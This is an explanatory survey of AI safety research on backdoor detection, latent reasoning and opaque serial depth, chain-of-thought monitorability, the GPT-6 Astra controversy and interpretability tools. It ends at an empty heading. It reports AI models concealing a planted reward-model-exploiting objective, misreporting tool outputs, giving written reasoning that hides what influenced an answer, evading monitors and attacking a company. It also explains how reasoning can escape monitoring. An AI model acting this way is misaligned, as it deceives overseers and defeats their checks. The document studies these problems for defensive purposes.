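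In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removing a backdoor without detecting it to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see. Their method builds on older work on self-correcting programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n, so totals wrap around at n, but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results, which cancels u. All three steps are right about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. The most common answer over many choices of u is therefore almost certainly correct, even if the program's direct answer for x + y is wrong.

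The paper proves similar results for cases where the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain simple rules such as shallow decision trees. Its method queries the model on inputs that look like ordinary data, whereas smoothing queries it on inputs near the original, where an attacker may have corrupted every answer. The method needs no access to the weights, and it works if the model is accurate on average, which a buyer can test. But the true answers must have the right mathematical structure, and nobody has shown that they do in image recognition or language. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could work in practice.

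### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who judges one input at a time while the model is running. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class, such as decision trees of a certain size.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from that distribution.
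3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class that differs from f on x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

Defence is possible because the trigger is chosen at random. If the attacker chose it, they could swap the roles of f and f*, and the defender could only guess which one they had been given. Real attackers do choose their triggers, so the positive results assume easier conditions for the defender than those found in practice.

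A defender with unlimited computing time can succeed with probability

1 − Θ(Vε),

where Θ hides a constant factor and V is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. The defender labels small random samples with the suspect function, learns a new function from each sample, and lets the new functions vote on the input in question. A rare backdoor seldom affects a small sample, so the vote usually gives the original answer. If V is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, the proof puts the failure rate at no more than about 1.5%. If ε is as large as 1/V, no defence is reliable.

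The same method is efficient whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples. But if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size, and so none works for all neural networks, which can simulate such circuits.

Some defences do not require learning. For decision trees of moderate size and evenly distributed inputs, the defender can just count the steps from an input to its answer, which takes no longer than running the tree once. If two trees rarely disagree but do disagree on x*, then x* must take a long path in at least one of them, and a random input rarely takes a long path in the original. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million takes more than 30 steps.

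Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences for other models, but they describe an obstacle found by Thomas Read. He constructed a logical formula that has a backdoor on a single input, yet each of the formula's gates receives every possible combination of signals on at least an eighth of random inputs. A monitor that checks individual gates for rare signals would therefore miss the backdoor.

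Records of how a model was made may help where inspecting the finished model fails. In the proof about circuits, a defender with the original key used to build the function could easily spot the trigger. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for an AI system that learns to behave well in training and badly afterwards. The developer of such a system could search the whole training record, which someone who only downloads the weights usually doesn't have.

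## Reasoning carried in hidden states

People can't read a language model's hidden vectors directly, but many models write out intermediate steps in plain text, known as a chain of thought, before answering a hard question. Developers use other models to check this text for signs of misbehaviour. In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, as saying that reading these records was one of the only ways to piece together how several OpenAI models came to attack the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Newer designs can carry more of the reasoning from step to step in hidden vectors, which researchers call latent reasoning and which a text-only monitor can't detect.

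### Why a standard transformer has to write

In a standard transformer, results move up from layer to layer and forward from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention at layer 10 can draw on what the lower layers computed for earlier tokens, but not on what layer 40 computed for them. Results from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the text, when the token the model outputs becomes input on the next run.

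The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a model can complete in one run. Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer can complete at most one step of a calculation, and a problem takes 1,000 steps in sequence. One run completes at most 60 steps, however long the prompt is. The model therefore needs at least 17 runs and has to write at least 16 tokens between them. It will probably need many more, because a token carries only about 17 bits of information.

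In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) turn this argument into a number that researchers can calculate for any architecture. They point out that, under widely believed conjectures, computations with only a few sequential steps cannot solve certain problems, including a standard form of planning. The argument does not apply to problems that a model can solve in a single run. The model can answer those with no written reasoning, or with text that has little to do with how it found the answer.

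### Continuous thought, loops and diffusion

An ordinary model turns its final hidden vector into a token, then looks up that token's vector to start the next run. COCONUT, a method from Meta, skips the token and feeds the final hidden vector straight back in as the next input, repeating this for several steps before the model writes an answer. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold 65,536 bits, thousands of times as many as a token, although a network could not use all of them.

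Looped transformers keep the text but do more work before each token. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, write such a model as

F(x) = head(M(M(… M(emb(x)) …))),

where emb turns tokens into vectors, M is a stack of L layers that the model applies T times with the same weights, and head chooses the next token. The effective number of layers is L × T. If only some of the layers repeat, it is L_fixed + T × L_loop. Ouro-2.6B, a small looped model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally applies them four times, so each token passes through the equivalent of 192 layers.

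In an ordinary looped model, the hidden chain ends whenever the model writes a token. One proposed variant shares stored attention data between passes, so the first pass on a new token can read what the last pass on an earlier token computed. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues warn in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) that the hidden chain in such a model can grow with every token, much as it does in COCONUT.

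A text diffusion model starts with a block of random tokens, called a canvas, and repeatedly revises the whole block. If only tokens pass from one revision to the next, a person can read every draft. Google's DiffusionGemma also passes along a vector for each position, so part of what it carries forward is not text.

### When a router sets the number of hidden passes

Mixture-of-recursions combines looping with the routers used in mixture-of-experts models. The router uses a token's hidden vector to set how many times that token goes through the shared layers. If the shared block has 12 layers and the limit is three passes, the word "the" might go through 12 layers and a number in a sum through 36.

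The input determines how much work the model does, but the output text does not show the additional work. An operator who counts output tokens could not tell a token that took one pass from one that took three. In principle, an attacker could choose text that sends most tokens through every pass, but the fixed limit on passes means this could at most triple the work in the shared layers. Anyone who can time individual tokens might also learn something about the router's choices.

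Ouro has a similar gate that can end the passes early for each token. Wang and colleagues ran Ouro on software that did not support the gate, so every token went through every pass. Their results, described below, therefore show the effect of more passes but not of stopping early. For designs with a variable number of passes, Sheffield and colleagues recommend tracking mainly the maximum number used in practice, along with the rough distribution.

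### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable intermediate step. Counting layers would be simpler, but engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead treat the network as a circuit of simple operations, each with one or two inputs, and define

Depth(f) = min over circuits C that compute f of (longest path in C).

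They then mark some points in the computation as readable, such as the tokens a model writes. The opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the next.

Taking the minimum depth over circuits keeps an inefficient implementation from making a model look deeper than it is. The circuits also need a size limit, because otherwise a huge lookup table covering every possible input would count as a very shallow circuit. Finding the minimum is usually intractable, but the depth of any circuit within the size limit that computes the function is an upper bound.

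The paper's smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units and one output. Multiplying by a weight takes one step, and so does replacing negative values with zero. Adding four numbers takes two steps: the first adds two pairs in parallel, and the second adds their totals.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the zero rule, which takes 1 + 1 = 2 steps.
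- In the second, each unit multiplies four values, adds the products and applies the zero rule, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies four values and adds the products, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The network performs 47 operations, but most of them can run in parallel, and no chain of dependent operations is longer than nine.

The same method gives these upper bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, where T is the number of tokens in the text.

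| Model | Formula | Bound at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds 20 steps to the largest model's bound, less than 0.2%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these figures by hand. They also released a program that takes seconds instead of hours, but its bounds for these models are 27% to 29% higher.

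The program's results do not settle whether mixture-of-experts models are shallower. The program gave a 28-layer mixture-of-experts model a bound of 4,096 and Gemma 3 12B a bound of 11,268, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concluded that experts probably reduce depth. But the two models differ in more than their experts. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) ran the program on newer models and found the opposite order. Gemma 4 26B A4B, which has experts, had a bound of 21,235, while the larger Gemma 4 31B, which has none, had 13,750.

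### How depth grows

The differences between architectures become much larger as models and texts grow. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of values in each vector, and T is the number of tokens. The table omits constant factors.

| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| COCONUT with K hidden steps | K × L × (log T + log D) |
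| Text diffusion that passes only readable tokens | Depth of one revision |
| Model with a lasting memory of hidden vectors | No limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network passes a hidden vector from each token to the next, so a chain of computation can run through all T tokens as well as all L layers. With 100 layers and 100,000 tokens, nearly all the depth comes from the length of the text.

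That rate does not apply to every model called recurrent. Mamba and DeltaNets normally update a hidden state token by token, but Sheffield and colleagues point out that both have a mathematically equivalent form that computes many updates in parallel. Depth is defined by the shallowest equivalent circuit, so these designs are only moderately deeper than a comparable transformer. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, uses a version of DeltaNets.

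### What counts as a readable step

All these figures depend on which steps a person can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest two ways to judge whether a step is readable. One is to test whether someone who sees only that step can answer questions about the model's reasoning. The other is to look at what the step was trained to do, since a step trained to imitate human writing will probably mean roughly what it would if a person had written it.

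Sheffield and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, turned the second approach into a specific rule. They published an early version on Redwood's blog in September 2026 and a paper in November. A step counts as readable if it meets three conditions:

- It began as part of a model trained to imitate material people can understand, such as text, code or images.
- It outputs only tokens that got their meaning from that training.
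- Nobody has modified the model to treat those tokens as a different kind of data.

They add that training must not backpropagate through the step the way it does through an ordinary hidden layer, because this could turn the step into a private code.

COCONUT's vectors and invented tokens with no human meaning both fail the second condition, even though the tokens are as small and discrete as words. Even fluent text fails the third condition if a developer has trained a model to encode another model's hidden vectors in it.

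For a standard transformer, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

where d is the number of values in each vector, S is the length of the text, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The next table applies it to a hypothetical model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens.

| Version of the model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
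| Original | 8,600 |
| Text twice as long | 8,700 |
| Vectors twice as wide | 9,000 |
| All layers applied twice | 17,200 |
| 1,000 COCONUT steps | 8,600,000 |

Ordinary growth in width and text length hardly changes the calculated depth, whereas latent reasoning can multiply it by a thousand. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a written chain of thought that had a depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Their count uses different basic operations from Google's program, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. They acknowledge as a flaw that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high score because of some long chains of very small calculations, which they do not consider worrying.

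By design, the rule counts chain-of-thought tokens as readable even if reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, turns them into gibberish. This lets a company calculate the depth before it trains a model, but a low figure doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the text.

### DiffusionGemma: 28.6 times as deep, or 1.1

That choice greatly changes the bound for DiffusionGemma, which revises its canvas up to 48 times and passes both tokens and vectors from each revision to the next. Engels and colleagues calculated a bound of 608,016 if nobody can read what is passed, which is 28.6 times the figure for the Gemma 4 model that DiffusionGemma is based on. If people can read it, the bound drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure. The larger bound is a worst case, since the model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions.

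Each vector is a blend of the vectors of all possible tokens, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. To find out which figure is more realistic, they kept only the tokens with a probability above 3%. This did not reduce performance on tests of mathematics, science and programming. More than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or closely resembled a word at or near the same position in the final text. The vectors therefore seem to hold mostly guesses about the next draft.

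This is good evidence that the state between revisions is largely readable, but the final text can still leave out steps that mattered. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate later numbers, and then replaced it, so only the intermediate drafts showed the digit. In another test, the model first answered that there are 9 square numbers between 400 and 800, filled in its reasoning below the answer, and then changed the answer to 8.

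DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 did about equally well on tests of how much a monitor could learn from their output. Part of the reason may be that DiffusionGemma writes long answers as many canvases, one after another, like an ordinary model. Engels and colleagues caution that heavy training on results alone could make future models of this type more opaque. DiffusionGemma counts as deep under Redwood Research's rule because its vectors are not tokens from the original training.

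### What depth does not measure

Depth measures how much sequential work an architecture allows between readable steps. It doesn't measure whether a trained model uses that capacity, or how much the model computes in parallel. A readable step also doesn't explain the computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a single point in a circuit as a snapshot of the computation, not the whole algorithm.

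Experiments on looped models suggest that running more passes can make their reasoning harder to monitor, but the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues gave Ouro models problems along with a user's correct guess, then scored how well a monitor could tell from the chain of thought that the model had relied on the guess. When the smaller model was told not to mention the guess, going from the default four passes to eight lowered the score from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. The other five tasks showed weaker or different trends. In a separate comparison, looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth, although the models also differed in their training.

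Monitoring can fail for reasons unrelated to architecture. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies one such reason, training that rewards the wrong thing. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions that an analysis based on depth would treat alike, such as which steps a model took and what influenced its answer. A model may have to write down a calculation and still leave out the hint that determined its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as a chain of five conditions, any of which can fail, the last being that the monitor catches the harm.

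Even when a model's reasoning is readable, seeing it can make a monitor miss more violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI did not disclose how many records the comparison used or why the monitor did worse. The institute suspects that models from the same family share blind spots.

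### Detecting backdoors in latent reasoning

When a model reasons in vectors, defenders also lose the written steps that might reveal a backdoor. Parekh (2026), in *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, tested detectors on backdoored latent-reasoning models with up to 3 billion parameters and measured their AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

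Without any examples of the trigger, a standard clustering method scored 0.555 on the smallest model. On the largest model, three other methods scored 0.47, 0.086 and 0.001. The last two scores are far worse than guessing because those methods rated triggered inputs as more normal than clean ones. Reversing the scores would have separated the inputs well, but a defender with no triggered examples would have no reason to reverse them.

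Probes trained on labelled examples of triggered and clean inputs scored 1.00. The hidden vectors therefore contained clear evidence of the backdoor, but finding it required examples that a defender normally doesn't have. The models were small, so the results may not carry over to larger ones.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Latent reasoning became a public controversy on September 1, 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *The Information*, a technology publication, cited an anonymous source who said Astra was a looped transformer (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers behind the Redwood definition, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

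Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses looping. Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture, and promised more details of Astra's design later.

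OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, says that Astra was substantially less monitorable than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the drop came from shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly so. When OpenAI compared chains of the same length, the gap largely closed in several tests but remained in others. In one set of health questions, a patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its written reasoning presented them as independent conclusions. Compared with the previous model, monitors that saw only Astra's actions did better, while monitors that saw everything generally did worse.

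Astra could also do far more with no written reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold in length, measured by the time a person would need. It also had more control over its chain of thought. In chains of roughly a thousand tokens, Astra followed instructions to change its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause this greater control, but it gives no similar assurance in the parts of its report on shorter reasoning. Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at the company, attributed the overall decline to more intelligent models and not to architecture, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

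Several critics told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) adds that Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper asking developers to evaluate and report monitorability.

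Pachocki's comparison may also understate the increase in depth, because it uses GPT-4 as the baseline instead of Astra's immediate predecessor. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. If GPT-4 had a depth of 9,000 and the predecessor 6,000, a model just within Pachocki's limit could have a depth of nearly 18,000, almost three times its predecessor's. They think that even a doubling equals years of ordinary growth, and that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause of the decline.

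The same number is the basis for calling the change small. Hashim considers the step potentially significant but very small, because a model at most twice as deep as GPT-4 must still write down much of its reasoning on hard problems. By contrast, a thousand steps of COCONUT would multiply depth by a thousand. Raschka questions whether looping has anything to do with hidden reasoning. The technology site Sify summarises the argument, which is that the technique is years old and nobody has publicly confirmed that it made Astra's reasoning harder to see. If the limit on depth is accurate, it rules out the more extreme fears about Astra, but it doesn't show how much a two- or threefold increase in depth contributed to the decline. Measuring that would require comparing otherwise similar models with and without looping.

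### Other findings on monitorability

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published in November 2026, Wang and other OpenAI researchers examined the company's models from GPT-5 to Astra. They found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, which supports the view that more capable models need to write less. But the Russian business magazine Инк reports that the study also links the decline in written reasoning to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation. A smaller model that writes at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computation. Companies that serve millions of requests therefore have a financial reason to choose the larger, less transparent model.

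Before Astra appeared, the UK AI Security Institute warned that some architectural changes could greatly reduce monitorability, according to Sheffield and colleagues, who cite its May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*. OpenAI acknowledges in its report on Astra that the model can sometimes get past monitors when testers instruct it to. The company is investigating alternatives to reading the chain of thought, such as monitoring activations directly, but says there is "real uncertainty" about whether its efforts will preserve confidence in monitoring as models become more capable.

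## Methods for reading hidden layers after training

When a model writes out less of its reasoning, monitors have to look for the rest in its activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as one reason why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities. The team used to aim for a complete account of how neural networks work, but now prioritizes research likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes monitoring activations more urgent. Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

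Some researchers train networks to be readable from the start. Those who have to work with a finished model mostly use probes, sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs, or other language models that describe its activations in words.

### Probes

A probe detects one property that a researcher has chosen in advance, such as dishonesty. Its input is a hidden vector h from one layer, and its output is a probability p:

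s = w·h + b,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

To find the weights w and the constant b, the researcher runs the model on examples with and without the property, records the vectors, and adjusts w and b until p is high for the first group and low for the second. A simpler version computes w from average activations. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes a hypothetical model with three neurons whose activations average [0.8, 0, 0.35] on text about cats. If w is that average and there is no constant, the vector [0.4, 0, 0.2] scores 0.39 and [0, 0.9, 0] scores 0.

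A probe that reads a vector of 8,192 numbers needs only 8,192 multiplications per token, while a large model needs billions, so operators can run probes on live traffic. Google has added them to production versions of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). False alarms are a harder problem, because they can outnumber correct detections when the behaviour is rare.

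Probes also need labelled examples, which an auditor looking for unknown behaviour doesn't have. Parekh's probes detected backdoors in latent reasoning perfectly, but only after training on inputs that contained the trigger. Auditors can create substitute examples, for instance by having the model play an honest character and then a dishonest one, and hope that the direction that separates the two in the model's activations also appears when the model deceives someone unprompted. But a probe learns whatever separates its two sets of examples, so if the dishonest ones contain more negations, it may learn to detect the word "not" instead of dishonesty.

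Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present in the vector, not that the model uses it. A model might represent a user's gender without this affecting its answer to a medical question. Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing the vector, for example from h to h + αw, and checking whether the answer changes. This test isn't conclusive, because directions overlap in a vector that represents many features, so moving the vector along one direction also changes others.

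### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder requires no labelled examples. It tries to recover the sum of features described under superposition, where each feature has a strength and a direction. From a hidden vector h, it computes

f = max(0, Ah + a), which gives one strength per feature,

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n + c, which is the rebuilt vector.

There are usually far more features than dimensions. Training adjusts the matrix A, the directions d and the constants a and c to minimise

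‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero so that each vector is represented by a few active features. A person or a language model then names each feature from the texts that activate it most.

The penalty also makes the method miss weak concepts. Suppose a concept has strength a in the vector, and its direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. The autoencoder's activation f for that concept minimises (a − f)² + λf, so f = a − λ/2, or zero if a is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 1 appears with strength 0.8, and one of strength 0.1 disappears. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a fixed number of active features. This avoids the shrinkage but still drops the weakest concepts, which might include a hidden motive.

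Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average vector. An FVE of 0.8 leaves 20% of the variation unexplained, and the score does not show whether the missing part matters. Concepts that are rare in the autoencoder's training data are especially likely to be missing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, recount an experiment by Bricken and colleagues on a model with a hidden objective. AI agents found the objective with an autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the incriminating documents.

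The names given to features can also mislead. *God Help Us* reports that a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection. It also reports that different teams mapping the same model got different results. Researchers who used these maps for practical tasks, such as lie detection, generally did no better than with simpler methods.

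Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire has argued that single neurons are much easier to read than most researchers believed. *I Can See Everything*, on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, reports Cammarata's preliminary estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Mowshowitz thinks the work is important but some reactions to it are overblown. If the estimate is right, auditors may depend less on sparse autoencoders, though they would still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce a behaviour.

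### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how features combine to produce one particular output. In the form that Anthropic introduced in its 2025 circuit-tracing work, researchers follow five steps:

1. Train sparse features to imitate the output of each feed-forward block, and put them in the blocks' place. The result is a replacement model.
2. Run one prompt through the original model and copy its attention pattern into the replacement, so that each token draws on the same earlier tokens.
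3. Add the remaining errors back as separate inputs, so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output, and remove the weak links.
5. Suppress or strengthen a feature in the original model, and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

Because steps 2 and 3 hold the complicated parts fixed, the contributions add up:

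input to feature t = Σ_s (strength of s × weight from s to t) + errors + constant.

Suppose feature t receives 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 from one feature, 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from another and 0.7 from errors. Half of its input comes from the first feature, and the 23% from errors is unexplained. A graph can look tidy even when a large share of the input is unexplained.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph to investigate why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored a tool's output. They gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote the answer, it drew on both numbers, but more strongly on its own answer than on the calculator's. This suggests the model had already worked out the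 sum, although its report misrepresented what the tool returned.

The graph covers one prompt, and the model might compute a different sum another way. The graph also doesn't explain why attention picked out certain earlier tokens, because the method copies the attention pattern instead of deriving it. Step 5 is essential because the graph describes the replacement model, and only an intervention in the original can show that both models work the same way.

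### Natural language autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs produce complicated output that someone still has to interpret, which is the problem that Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) sets out to solve. A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with a written description. It consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives a hidden vector h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, reads only z and tries to rebuild h. Training rewards the verbaliser, and adjusts the reconstructor, for reducing

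‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector.

This formula does not require the description to be true or readable. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on ordinary summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style. FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. To check whether the descriptions contained a private code, they paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

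In at least one case, the method explained a model's odd behavior. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. To find this with a probe, a researcher would have had to decide in advance to test for it.

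Researchers can also test a description by editing it and checking whether the model's output changes. In one case, the description of a vector from the end of a couplet's first line indicated that Opus 4.6 planned to end the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted the original and edited descriptions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then used "mouse" or "house" as the rhyme about half the time, so the description had captured something the model used. However, replacing the original vector with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change the rhyme.

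### Activation oracles and word lists

An activation oracle is a language model that takes a hidden vector and a question about it, and writes an answer. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained oracles for four models on about a million examples, which pair vectors with questions whose answers the researchers already know from the text. Training took 10 processor-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to test whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers present the two options in both orders, because an oracle may favour the one it reads last.

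Other tools produce lists of words. The logit lens takes a vector from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally turns the final vector into token scores. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more elaborate tool of this kind, the J++ lens, which revealed intermediate steps in a model's reasoning better than its predecessors did. They ask readers to treat this as an early laboratory result.

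### How a fluent description can be wrong

A verbaliser or oracle always produces fluent text, even when the text does not match the vector. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one natural language autoencoder produced text that included the name of a specific chronicle the passage did not mention. False claims of this kind were common, and further training did not make them less common.

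Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found several signs that a claim is reliable. Claims about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim from a description also worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the effect was too noisy to judge individual claims. These checks all concern claims about the input text, which anyone can verify by reading it. Nobody has known correct answers against which to check claims about a model's beliefs or plans. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test, calls claims that don't fit the text "implausible" instead of "false". A description that mentions dogs when the text is a baking recipe is probably wrong, but the researchers cannot rule out that the model's computation involved dogs.

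The best available substitute is to change what the model should believe and see whether the descriptions change too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. They described 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted a response as aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of responses were aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. The rate tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. It also rose when they steered the activations towards the idea of a test and fell when they steered them away from it.

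This supports using the measure to compare evaluations, but not to estimate how often the model believes it is being tested. If each description had a 0.1% chance of a false mention, checking 50 descriptions per response would wrongly flag 4.9% of responses (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The measure also misses some cases. In a test that tempted the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions revealed awareness less often than the model's own writing did.

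Another weakness of oracles is that the question suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded questions slightly, their oracles' scores changed by up to 10%. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, fabricated an explanation about memorable brand names. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the vector and base its answer on that text. A correct answer may then reveal nothing that a reader of the text would have missed. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that it is absent.

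Written descriptions also require a lot of computation. At 500 tokens per description, describing one vector for each token of a 10,000-token transcript would produce five million tokens of text, so auditors have to choose which vectors to describe.

### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers test auditing tools by planting a behaviour in a model and asking someone who doesn't know about it to find it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and to conceal this. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 such errors, including a preference for chocolate in recipes. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four human teams found the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes on this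 task depended crucially on access to the training data.

In a repeat of the task, an AI agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acted as the auditor. The agent could identify the root cause using only conversation and a natural language autoencoder. The researchers had not reliably seen this with earlier tools. The agent typically got the audited model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions of this behavior as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable improvement. They revealed features for individual quirks, such as chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

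When the agent could use a simpler method, searching the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the Oxford study almost at once, and the autoencoder added nothing. Two choices may have helped the new tool. The verbaliser started as a copy of the suspect model, so it already contained the knowledge it had to reveal. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued.

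### A game the auditors lost

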